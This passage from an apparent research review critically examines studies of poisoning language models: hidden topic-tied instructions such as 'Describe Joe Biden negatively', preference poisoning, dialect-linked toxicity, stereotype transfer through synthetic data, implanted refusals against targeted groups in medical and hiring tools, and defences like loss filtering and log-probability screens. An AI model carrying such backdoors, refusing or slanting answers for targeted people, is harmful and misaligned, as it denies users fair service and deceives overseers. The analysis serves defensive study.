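A poisoned model can also answer every question but slant what it says about the target. The demographic parity gap doesn't reveal this because it only compares how often a model answers. *PoisonForge* gives a fairly innocuous example of altered content, in which the model puts a chosen year or name into its poems. Other researchers have made models describe politicians, religions and ethnic groups differently.

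### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, describe the attack as an instruction that nobody types. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction *p*, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The poisoned model M should then treat a prompt *x* as follows:

M(x) = the response to *x* followed by *p*, if *x* is about the topic

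M(x) = the response to *x*, otherwise

To produce the training data, Yan and colleagues had another model answer questions about the target topic with the instruction attached, then left the instruction out of the examples. Shu and colleagues made their refusals in much the same way, but used randomly chosen questions instead of questions about one topic. Yan and colleagues also tested randomly chosen questions for comparison.

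They replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, a poisoning rate of 1%, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows, for 200 test questions per topic, the percentage of replies that ChatGPT judged negative about the topic.

| Topic | Unpoisoned model | Poison on random questions | Poison on the topic | Teacher model, openly instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
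| OpenAI | 6.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The last column is for the teacher, the model that wrote the poisoned answers. The poisoned model was about as negative as the teacher, and poisoning more than 1% of the data had no further effect. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant, so this attack can't reach the 90% success rate of targeted refusals.

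With 52 poisoned examples (0.1%), 40% of the replies about Biden from Yan and colleagues' model were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. The model that Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned refused only 4% of target questions at the same 0.1% rate and 14% with 50 examples, even though it trained for 100 passes and Yan and colleagues' model trained for three. This fits poorly with the idea that refusals are generally easier to implant than new content. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because one politician is a narrower target than men or lawyers, and Yan and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead of training an adapter.

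Poisoning barely affected scores on ordinary quality tests. GPT-4 rated replies to general instructions at 5.1 out of ten for the clean model and 5.0 for the model poisoned against Biden. On questions about Biden, the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but an evaluator would have to test that topic to see the drop. Asking the model in each prompt to avoid bias barely changed the slant. The same request worked better on GPT-3.5-turbo, which Yan and colleagues poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It reduced the share of negative replies about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

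### Poisoned preferences

Many developers follow supervised fine-tuning with preference learning, in which the model trains on pairs of replies, one marked as better. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoning at this stage in 21 models. One attack altered 3% of the pairs so that the reply marked as better mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ended with a fixed phrase. Averaged over the four subjects, the phrase raised the share of replies that mentioned the chosen subject by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by about 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to poisoning.

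This is only indirect evidence about topic-based bias, because the attack needs a trigger and a model can mention Trump without taking a side. It does show that an attacker can change what a model talks about without altering the supervised examples. In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse replies on a chosen quality. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by at most 12.

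Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the poisoning rate, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model. Their own equations suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where *f* is the share of replies that mention Tesla and *r* is the poisoning rate. At 3% poisoning this gives about 4.5%. At 0.1% it gives 0.07%, compared with 0.06% for no poison at all. An exponential curve of this kind is nearly flat at the low end, so very small amounts of poison do very little.

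### A dialect as the target

A slant can also depend on who is asking, which a user's dialect can suggest. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American English with toxic replies based on ten stereotypes about Black Americans. They mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs into ordinary instruction data and trained adapters for two small Llama 3.2 models. They tested each model with prompts in African American English and the same prompts in standard American English.

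The table shows the toxicity of the replies as scored by Detoxify, an automatic classifier, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for African American English and the second is for standard English.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
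| 0.33% | 50 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 0.66% | 100 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 1.31% | 200 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |
| 5% | 200 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, both models were much more toxic towards users of African American English, and the gap between dialects widened. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same pattern, so the basic effect is probably real. The rest of the table is erratic. Four of the six poisoned 3-billion-parameter models were less toxic in African American English than the unpoisoned one, which contradicts the paper's claim that even minimal exposure to poison significantly increases toxicity. Abbas and colleagues also claim that larger models are more susceptible, but at 1.31% the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4. They give no margins of error and don't mention repeat runs.

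They also had GPT-4o check the replies for stereotypes, because a polite reply can still be demeaning. At 5% poisoning, it found stereotypes in 72% of the larger Llama model's replies to African American English. For a small Qwen model, the share stayed between 32% and 42% at every poisoning rate, from 4 poisoned examples to 200. The published figures don't include an unpoisoned version of that model. Since 4 examples produced nearly as many stereotypes as 200, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o would have flagged about a third of the replies without any poison.

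This attack was also conspicuous. The poisoned models responded to hostile prompts with racial slurs that were not in the training data, while the clean models refused those prompts. Abbas and colleagues report no test of general utility.

### Text that never mentions the target

In all these attacks, anyone reading the poisoned examples could see the unwanted behaviour. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a stereotype about a group using text that doesn't mention that group. They first weakened a model's safety training and told it to treat the stereotype as fact. This "teacher" then wrote creative-writing replies, computer code or solutions to maths problems. The researchers removed anything that referred to the group and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest.

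The experiments used four stereotypes: that Muslims are dangerous, that poor people are lazy, that Black people are more athletic than intelligent, and that men make better leaders. The student models were built on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. In the main experiment, each student learned from a teacher built on the same base model.

Cho and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation from earlier work. The log-probability that a model gives a reply *r* to a prompt *p* under a background instruction *s* is roughly

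log p(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(s), φ(p, r)⟩

where ψ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the instruction, φ(p, r) is one that represents the prompt and reply, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Text written under a biased instruction is, on average, slightly more probable under that instruction than without it. One story carries almost no information about the instruction. Over thousands of stories the small differences add up, and training on them moves the student towards behaving as if it had received the instruction itself. The result would resemble virtual prompt injection, but without any examples about the target.

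The text was less harmless than the paper's title suggests. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for unsafe content, flagged about 3% of the creative-writing examples, though none for the intended stereotype. One reply to a request for a short nature poem recommended Adolf Hitler's paintings as inspiration. Someone who read a few hundred examples would probably suspect the teacher but not be able to tell which group was the target.

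The students also trained only on the teacher's text, up to 3,700 creative-writing examples for each stereotype, so the poisoning rate was in effect 100%. The study therefore applies to a developer who takes a whole dataset from one supplier. It doesn't show what happens if such text makes up 1% of a larger mix.

### How BBQ scores bias

Cho and colleagues measured the students' bias with *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark of 58,492 questions built from handwritten templates. A typical item might describe a Muslim man and a Christian man near a building where a fire broke out, then ask which of them started it. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) explains that one answer fits the stereotype, one goes against it and the third is "unknown". Cho and colleagues used the ambiguous items, in which "unknown" is correct because the text gives no evidence either way.

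Let S be the number of stereotyped answers and A the number of answers that go against the stereotype. The raw bias is

β = (S − A) / (S + A)

and the accuracy-scaled score is

AccSc = 100 × β × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 30 and the opposite answer to 10. Then β is 0.5 and the score is 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. Because 1 − accuracy is simply (S + A) divided by the number of questions N, the formula reduces to

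AccSc = 100 × (S − A) / N

which is how *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the benchmark, writes it, apart from the factor of 100. A rise of 25 points means that stereotyped answers have gained 25 percentage points on their opposites.

BBQ also asks the reverse question, for example which man had nothing to do with the fire. The stereotyped answer is then the Christian, so a model that names the Muslim every time is not scored as stereotyping. But a score of zero can come either from a model that always answers "unknown" or from one that gives stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equally often.

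A model's score can also rise because it answers "unknown" less often, even if it leans towards the stereotype no more than before. This can't explain the largest result. The original Llama model scored 2.4 for Muslims and, according to Cho and colleagues, answered "unknown" to roughly 30% to 40% of ambiguous questions, so its β was about 0.04. At that β, it would have scored only about 4 even if it had never answered "unknown". After training on the biased teacher's creative writing, it scored 48.8, so it must have become much more likely to choose the stereotyped answer.

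### Which biases carried over

With creative writing, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. These averages use the best checkpoint for each stereotype, chosen after the fact. With a fixed three passes over the data, the rises were 21.6, 19.3 and 13.5 points. Code had a weaker effect, raising the score by an average of 7.9 points across the three families.

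The stereotype about Muslims produced the largest rise in each family, but it also seems to have been tested with the fewest questions. All the published base and final scores for Muslims are multiples of 1/82, which suggests there were only 82 questions. Each score would then have a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. Llama's rise of 46.3 points is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between that and Mistral's rise of 35.4 could easily be due to chance.

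The bias was mostly specific to the intended group. After three passes, Llama's score for Muslims had risen by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. The effect was less clearly specific for gender. Llama's score rose by 16.0 points for men and by 8.4 for the other gender groups, so about half of the increase was not specific to men. Cho and colleagues show this comparison for only eight of the twelve combinations of model and stereotype.

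Both the weakened teacher and the biased instruction were necessary. In Llama, giving the biased instruction to a teacher with intact safety training lowered the average score by 3.4 points, and using a weakened teacher without the instruction raised it by 4.7. Combining the weakened teacher with the instruction raised it by 21.6. Because the instruction did not raise the score on its own, the share of the effect that Cho and colleagues attribute to it, about 78%, has little meaning.

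Transfer between model families was much weaker. Mistral's average increase in bias was 19.3 points with its own teacher but 6.6 with a Llama teacher, and OLMo's went from an increase of 13.5 to a decrease of 2.7. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was an exception on the Muslim stereotype, where its bias rose 23.2 points with a Llama teacher and 11.0 with its own, but on the other three it barely changed or became less biased. An attacker would therefore do best knowing which base model the victim uses. The publisher of a dataset can't control that, but a good guess may be enough because so many developers start from the same few models.

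Poisoning also seems to work better when the bias matches an existing prejudice. Cho and colleagues asked Llama student models open questions and had GPT-4o decide which answers were biased. Training on the stereotype that poor people are lazy raised the share of biased answers by 61.6 percentage points, while training on the opposite idea, that they are diligent, raised it by 4.6. For Black people, the increases were 49.6 points for "athletic" and 3.6 for "academic", and for Muslims, 26.4 for "dangerous" and 2.4 for "safe".

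Cho and colleagues argue that any movement in the unusual direction shows that the attack injects a bias rather than merely bringing out one left by pretraining. That argument relies on very small changes. The published percentages are consistent with about 500 answers per category, and with that many, a difference of up to 5 points could be chance. The more than tenfold gap suggests that this method mainly strengthens associations the model already has, so an attacker can spread a familiar prejudice more easily than a new one.

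The paper found no clear transfer of bias through maths data. Neither of the two Qwen students gained more than 2.5 points on any stereotype, and Cho and colleagues suggest that maths solutions allow too little freedom in wording to carry the signal. Llama's score for Muslims, however, fell by 26.8 points after three passes of maths training, nearly as much as creative writing had raised it, and its scores for the other three groups also fell. The paper doesn't include a comparison with maths data from an unbiased teacher, so the cause is unknown. The maths teachers also appear to have been much larger than the students, at 70 and 32 billion parameters, which could partly explain the weak transfer.

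### Did the students keep their abilities?

Cho and colleagues conclude that capability tests would fail to detect the attack. They base this on a table showing how accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP (short Python programs) changed after three training passes on creative writing.

| Student | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
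| Mistral-7B | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Cho and colleagues give the unit as percentage points, which is hard to believe. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so one problem is worth about 0.08 points, and Mistral's loss of 0.03 points would be less than half a problem. The usual MBPP test has 500 programs, worth 0.2 points each, so each of the three changes in that column would be less than one program. Averages over repeated runs could produce such values, but they don't mention any.

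The changes would also be far too small for fine-tuned models. In *PoisonForge*, fine-tuning moved benchmark scores by an average of 1.0 point, some up and some down, so nine changes in a row of 0.12 points or less would be extremely unlikely.

If the values are fractions, Llama lost 12 percentage points on science and 9 on maths, and OLMo lost 10 and 5. Anyone who ran these benchmarks before and after fine-tuning would notice the drop. The paper's appendix gives no raw scores, so neither reading can be confirmed, but fractions seem much more likely. Until the raw scores are available, this study shouldn't count as evidence that the attack leaves general utility intact.

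Training only on creative writing may weaken a model's maths even without poisoning, so a large drop in performance relative to the original models wouldn't necessarily come from the bias. A clean baseline, trained on the same kind of writing from an unbiased teacher, would show whether the poison adds to the drop. If it doesn't, a developer who notices the drop may blame the choice of training data and never suspect an attack.

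### Slanted answers compared with refusals

A slanted answer can be harder to notice than a refusal because it can look complete, whereas a refusal doesn't give users what they asked for. On their project page, Yan and colleagues show a poisoned model's reply about Biden and gun control. It correctly lists background checks and a ban on assault weapons among his proposals, then adds that many critics think he has not done enough. A reader with no other answer for comparison has little reason to object, and Yan and colleagues themselves found the bias in such replies hard to identify without outside sources. Other slants are more obvious. One of Cho and colleagues' student models flatly told users that a homeless man was probably the thief and that rich people don't usually shoplift.

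Slants are also harder to measure than refusals. Most refusals are easy to classify, but a judge of tone has to decide what a fair answer would look like, and may itself be biased. The unpoisoned model isn't a neutral baseline either. Alpaca was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its replies, and training it to favour him raised this to 93%. An evaluator who saw only the 93% figure couldn't tell whether anyone had tampered with the model.

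Multiple-choice tests such as BBQ avoid having to judge tone, but they measure only whom a model picks in a made-up situation, not whether it describes a party's tax policy fairly. A change in a cautious model's prejudices might also hardly show. The original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, answered "unknown" to at least 94% of ambiguous questions. BBQ's ambiguous items wouldn't expose censorship either, because a model that has learned to avoid a group altogether might answer "unknown" whenever that group comes up and get a perfect score on them. Such a model would lose accuracy on the BBQ items in which the text does give the answer, so an evaluator should run those too and count refusals separately.

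Paired prompts are also less decisive as evidence of slant than of refusal. If a model explains one party's health policy and refuses to explain the other's, the operator has to justify the difference. If it explains both but criticises one more than the other, the operator can reply that the policies differ and that every criticism is accurate. A single answer will rarely settle that argument, so the person complaining would need replies to many questions about the target and comparable topics, from both the suspect model and a clean baseline, and a standard of fairness that both sides accepted before seeing the results.

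## Effects in applications and after further fine-tuning

Most people use a language model through an application. The developer may have trained the model further for a particular job, and the application may add details about the user to every prompt or pass the model's reply to another step that the user never sees. Al Mamun and colleagues tested implanted refusals in three such settings and found these results at a poisoning rate of 1%.

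| Test | Model | Target | Result for the target | Result for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | Llama-7B | Patients listed as South Asian | 23% of questions refused | Close to 0% |
| Nine chat tasks | Llama2-7B | Users from one ethnic group | Up to 40% of requests refused | About 2% |
| Hiring tool | Llama2-13B | Stanford graduates | 27% of suitable candidates rejected | 2% |

### A medical assistant

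The medical test follows the route a poisoned adapter would probably take in practice. Al Mamun and colleagues first trained a poisoned adapter for Llama-7B. They then fine-tuned it, as a developer who had unknowingly downloaded a poisoned adapter might, for 50 passes on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges, with safety examples mixed in. The 1% refers only to the data for the original adapter.

The finished assistant refused 23% of 100 medical questions from patients listed as South Asian. The reported ΔDP is also 23 points, so the assistant must have refused almost none of the same questions when the patients were listed with other ethnicities. With 100 questions, the true refusal rate for South Asian patients could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%, but chance can't explain the gap.

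ChatDoctor records the patient's ethnicity before the conversation starts, so the target is present even when the question is about a sprained ankle. Withholding ethnicity from the model would be one precaution, but Al Mamun and colleagues point out that some conditions, and the normal ranges of some test results, vary between ethnic groups, so the advice might get worse. ChatDoctor also collects the patient's name, and a poisoned model might infer ethnicity from that, though the test doesn't show whether it would.

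It is also unclear how far the refusals had to generalise, because the paper describes the poisoned data for men, Democrats, gamers and lawyers, but not for South Asian patients. If the poisoned examples covered many subjects, the refusals carried over to medical questions and persisted through a large amount of medical training. If the examples were medical questions in ChatDoctor's own format, the result is less surprising.

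An operator could easily overlook refusals at this rate. If 5% of patients belong to the target group, refusing 23% of their questions raises the overall refusal rate by only about 1.2 percentage points. A patient in the target group is more likely to notice, because someone who asks five questions has a 73% chance of at least one refusal if refusals are independent. But the patient may mistake a refusal for medical caution, and can't tell that the assistant would have answered someone else.

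### Nine everyday tasks

The second test covered business, career, creative, education, general, health, marketing, personal and technology requests. Al Mamun and colleagues assumed that the application collects each user's profile and includes it in the prompt. The prompt for a marketing slogan would then include the user's ethnicity, just as the prompt for a medical question does in ChatDoctor.

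At 1% poisoning, the model refused 40% of requests from the target group, with a ΔDP of 38 points. Refusals rose further with more poisoning. In the main experiment, the same model refused an average of 40% of target questions across four targets at 1% poisoning. So the attack seems to work about as well on ordinary requests from members of a group as on questions about a topic.

The phrase "up to 40%" suggests a maximum, and the paper gives no separate figures for the nine tasks. Refusals might, for example, be common on health tasks and rare on marketing tasks. Refusals for other ethnicities stayed below 10% at every poisoning rate, but without a clean baseline it is impossible to tell how many of those the poison caused.

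### A rejected candidate and no visible refusal

In the hiring test, the tool gives the model a job description and a CV. The model summarises the CV against the selection criteria, then decides whether the candidate is a good fit. Al Mamun and colleagues trained the model to refuse at the first step when the CV belongs to a Stanford graduate. To do this, they adapted a kind of training that developers can use to make models leave harmful material out of summaries. They added the poisoned examples to a screening dataset of about 5,000 examples, so a poisoning rate of 1% probably means about 50 poisoned examples.

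A refusal lists no degree, skills or work experience. When the model scores the candidate on that text, nothing in it matches the job description, and the tool rejects the candidate.

The researchers tested 100 CVs from Stanford graduates who fitted the job. The tool rejected 27% of them, but only 2% when the researchers replaced Stanford with another university and changed nothing else. The gap is 25 points, although the paper gives the ΔDP as about 27. The researchers don't report how a clean version of the tool treats Stanford graduates. If it favours them, the poison's effect was larger than 25 points.

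The paper also doesn't say how often the model refused to write a summary. Let *s* be the share of Stanford CVs that it refused to summarise, *b* the rejection rate after a refusal and *a* the rejection rate after a normal summary. Then

rejection rate = s × b + (1 − s) × a

If *a* is 2%, as for the other universities, and every refusal led to a rejection, the model must have refused to summarise about 26% of the Stanford CVs. If only half of the refusals led to rejections, it must have refused about 52%.

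The experiment doesn't establish that the missing summary caused the rejections, though this is the most natural explanation. The same poisoned model did both steps in one conversation, so the CV was presumably still available when it made the decision. The model might have written a proper summary for some candidates and then rejected them, or refused to give a decision. A test in which a clean model scores the summaries would show how much of the harm comes from the summary step.

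A recruiter who uses such a tool may see only a score or a decision, because the refusal is intermediate text that the software passes on and may not store. The rejection doesn't look odd, since employers turn down most applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, including 20 suitable Stanford graduates. The tool would reject about five of the 20 instead of perhaps one or none, which raises the overall rejection rate by about half a percentage point. Applicants can't tell what happened because they get the usual rejection letter, whereas a patient whose question is refused can rephrase it or complain.

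Removing names from CVs wouldn't help. The screening method that the researchers followed already anonymises them, but the model could still see the university.

A developer who expects this failure can catch it fairly easily. An apology is never a valid summary, so the program can check for refusals and send those CVs to a person. The harm therefore depends on the program's design as well as on the model. This check would not catch a poisoned model that wrote a normal-looking summary but left out the candidate's best qualifications. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test this kind of poisoning.

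### What later fine-tuning removes

The medical test shows that some refusals persist after further training. It doesn't show how many disappeared, because the paper gives no refusal rate from before the medical fine-tuning. The hiring test doesn't measure whether the poison's effects persist through further training, since the poison was in the tool's own training data.

Al Mamun and colleagues studied persistence more directly by fine-tuning a poisoned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples about cricket. They don't state which poisoned adapters they started from, so the starting rates below are the most likely ones, taken from the main experiment with 12% poisoning.

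| Target | Likely starting refusal rate | Rate after 150 passes | Share of refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 93% | 26% | 28% |
| Men | 88% | 27% | 31% |
| Gamers | 90% | 19% | 21% |
| Lawyers | 91% | 20% | 22% |

The researchers rightly stress that fine-tuning does not eliminate the bias completely, since a model that refuses a quarter of all questions about men is still badly biased. But if these starting rates are correct, training on cricket removed about three-quarters of the refusals, which doesn't fit the "Refuse Forever" in the paper's title. If the adapters had only 2% poisoning, the starting rate would have been about 68%, and about a third of the refusals would have survived.

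The paper attributes the lower rates for gamers and lawyers to greater forgetting, because the poisoned examples for those targets covered more contexts. But with 100 questions per target, the seven-point difference between the two pairs of targets could well be chance.

The number of passes is also a poor guide to how severe the test was, because once a model has memorised 1,000 answers, training on them again changes its weights very little. A larger and more varied dataset might have removed more of the refusals, but many developers stop after a few passes, which might remove fewer. The text gives exact rates only for the 150th pass.

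During the cricket training, the model lost most of its implanted refusals but mostly kept its safe behaviour on harmful requests. Its safety score was between 85 and 96 at the eight points measured, compared with 94 to 96 for the poisoned models in the main experiment. Its helpfulness score was between 4.02 and 4.20. Perhaps the link between the target and refusal is weaker than the general habit of refusing harmful requests. The comparison is rough, though, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

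The medical model may have kept more of its refusals than the cricket-trained one. If its refusal rate started near Llama2-7B's 40% at the same poisoning rate, it kept more than half of its refusals. The safety examples in the medical data may have helped, since they kept training the model to refuse. But this is a guess, because there is no measured starting rate and the two experiments used different base models and targets.

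### Repairing a model on purpose

The cricket experiment is a reasonable approximation of what happens when a developer knows nothing about the poison and trains the model for some other purpose. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a developer knows the target and trains on questions about it with proper answers. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test this kind of training, but there is good reason to expect it to work better.

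Suppose the model refuses a question with probability *s*, and the training example contains a real answer. The part of the loss that depends on the choice between refusing and answering is

−ln(1 − s)

When the model is trained to answer a cricket question that it refuses 2% of the time, its tendency to refuse adds about 0.02 to the loss. For a question about men that it refuses 90% of the time, it adds 2.3, more than a hundred times as much. Training on examples about the target therefore reduces the refusals directly. Cricket examples weaken them mainly as a side effect, by changing weights that the model also uses for other questions.

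Deliberate repair could still leave gaps. The developer has to know the target. Repairing a broad target probably takes answered examples from many contexts, for the same reason that implanting it takes more poisoned data. Training on questions about men's health might not restore answers about men's clothing or scholarships for men, so the developer would have to test the repaired model on contexts that the repair data didn't include.

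The closest real example involves political censorship that a developer built in, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning. Perplexity fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to remove its refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that this worked in the full-precision model, but that a version compressed to 8 bits per weight again refused in line with the Chinese government's position. Rounding the weights may have undone some of the small changes made by the fine-tuning.

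Later changes to a model can also trigger new refusals. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) produced models that showed substantial over-refusal only after further fine-tuning. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) produced models that did so only after compression. A developer should therefore test the final version that users will get, after all training and compression, even if the downloaded version passed every check.

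### Whether it has happened outside the laboratory

One team ran all three application tests and the cricket experiment as simulations. No real patients or job applicants took part, and the paper doesn't mention repeated training runs. In a separate simulation, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) poisoned a security tool so that it cleared every malicious test alert from one named user, though it did this by mislabelling the alerts rather than refusing to assess them.

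As of October 2026, there seems to be no documented case of an attacker implanting targeted refusals in a model that people use. The reported incidents are of other kinds. *Data poisoning*, a web page by the security company Vectra AI, describes malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. This isn't evidence about poisoned answers, but it shows that a harmful upload can become prominent on the site, even though most uploads attract few downloads.

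Lakera, another security company, lists a 2025 case in which hidden instructions in public code reportedly ended up in the training data of a DeepSeek model, which then followed them whenever its input contained a certain phrase. In its own account, 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI, traces the idea to discussions about whether such poisoning was feasible. Even if the claim is correct, the attack relied on a trigger and was not meant to censor a topic.

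The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried targeted refusal. A victim would first have to suspect that an apology or a rejection letter was the result of tampering. To prove it, they would need access to the model and a clean one to compare it with, which patients and job applicants don't normally have.

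## Screening training data, adapters, activations and shared updates

People who build or host a model can look for poison before it reaches users. A developer who trains on other people's data can screen it first. Someone who downloads an adapter can inspect its weights, or run it and record its activations. In federated learning, the server can inspect the update each participant sends. Al Mamun and colleagues tried at least one published check at each of these points, and SAI got past all of them. However, some of their tests were too small or too poorly matched to the attack to show that the checks can't work. They also did not test the simplest check, reading the refusals in the training data.

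### Discarding high-loss examples

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, proposed discarding the training examples with the highest loss, those whose responses the model predicts worst. They reasoned that a model learns ordinary tasks much faster than it learns the poison, so the poisoned examples should still have a high loss after a few passes through the data.

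Al Mamun and colleagues tested this filter by training Llama-7B for six passes on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48 of the 100 poisoned examples. Discarding half at random would remove 50 on average, give or take about 10, so the filter did no better than chance. It also discarded about half of the good data, so the remaining 5,000 examples were still about 1% poisoned.

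Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because an aligned model has already learned to refuse, so the refusals never have a particularly high loss. That may be part of the reason, but if refusals were much easier to learn than ordinary answers, their loss would be unusually low and the filter would have removed far fewer than half of them. It removed 48% of the poisoned examples, which suggests that they were about as hard to learn as everything else, unless that figure also counts the matched answers about other groups, whose higher loss could have offset the refusals' lower loss. The explanation also assumes an aligned model, and Llama-7B appears to be a base model without alignment.

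Another published filter discards the examples that a model forgets most during further fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues dismiss it without running it, arguing that SAI's refusals survive such fine-tuning. But in their cricket experiment, the model probably lost about three-quarters of its implanted refusals while its helpfulness score held steady. The poisoned examples could therefore be among the most forgotten, so the filter is worth testing.

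### Reading the refusals by hand

A developer can also have a person read every training example that ends in a refusal. Al Mamun and colleagues recommend this because a few hundred safety examples are enough to keep a model safe, but they consider it impractical for large datasets. It is practical for datasets the size of theirs. With 2% poisoning, their 10,000 examples would contain 300 safety examples and at most 200 implanted refusals. Reading all 500 at a minute each would take a little over eight hours.

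A person reading the training data can recognize a bad example without knowing the attacker's target. A harmless question about scholarships for men shouldn't be answered with an apology and a refusal, and dozens of similar examples about the same group would be hard to miss.

Reading a sample of the refusals in the training data might be enough to raise suspicion. The narrow attack on questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy used about 20 poisoned examples. If they were mixed with 300 legitimate refusals, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. One odd refusal could be an honest mistake, so a reader who finds one should read the rest.

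Reading the refusals takes longer as the dataset grows. If 3% of a million examples are safety refusals, reading all 30,000 would take 500 hours at one minute each. Another language model could first sort them by whether the request is harmful, so that people read only the refusals of harmless requests. The developer also has to find the refusals, and searching for common refusal phrases will miss some.

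Having people read the training data looks like the most promising data check for explicit refusals in a small dataset, though nobody seems to have measured how many implanted refusals readers catch. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished adapter without the data, and it doesn't find slanted answers.

### A log-probability screen for hidden bias

Reading is of little use against the synthetic data that Cho and colleagues produced, in which no example mentions the target group. They propose a statistical screen instead. For each prompt *p* and reply *r* in the dataset, a reference model computes

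w = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

where *s* is a statement of the suspected bias. The average of *w* over the dataset should be high if a teacher model wrote the replies under a similar instruction.

Adding almost any sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities, so the screen also needs a comparison. Cho and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 control sentences that have the same grammatical form but describe nature. If the suspected statement is that Muslims are violent, a control might call volcanoes unpredictable. The score is

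z = (average w for the suspected statement − mean of the 20 control averages) / (standard deviation of the 20 control averages)

and the screen flags a dataset if *z* is above 3.

It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. The table also shows how much the creative writing raised each stereotype's BBQ bias score, averaged over the three student models.

| Stereotype | Average rise in bias score (creative writing) | Creative-writing datasets flagged | Code datasets flagged |
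|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 36.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Men make better leaders | 19.6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Black people are more athletic than intelligent | 13.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Poor people are lazy | 12.4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that biases that carry over more strongly to the student are easier for the screen to detect. The results for the stereotype about Muslims fit that conclusion, but those for the stereotype about men don't. The stereotype about men raised the students' bias more than the one about Black people did, yet the screen caught only one of its three creative-writing datasets. OLMo's bias score for men rose by 22.3 points after training on a dataset with a *z* of only 1.21, so a developer can't assume that a dataset with a low score is harmless.

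The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. The neutral data had no bias instruction, so the 12 neutral tests may have used only three sets of text, one per model, each screened for four stereotypes. Their *z* scores averaged about 1.2, whereas those of a well-calibrated test should average close to zero. Perhaps sentences about people affect the probabilities differently from sentences about volcanoes.

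The neutral text also came from ordinary models, while the biased text came from teachers with weakened safety training. Some of the high scores could therefore reflect the weakened training rather than the specific bias. Screening text from a weakened teacher with no bias instruction would show how much the weakening contributes.

The tester must guess the bias and have a suitable reference model. In these tests, each model judged text that it or its own weakened version had written. When Cho and colleagues used a model from another family, even neutral data scored as high as 6.15. A developer who buys data may not know which model wrote it. The datasets also came entirely from one teacher, and if only 1% of a mix came from a biased teacher, the average of *w* would hardly change.

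In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that data filters were not enough to protect against covert poisoning, and recommended also auditing models after training.

### Inspecting an adapter's weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise poisoned adapters from their weights alone. They first built a library of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters. Most of the poisoned adapters make the model give a wrong label or produce toxic text in response to a trigger, such as a rare word, a fixed sentence or a biblical style of writing.

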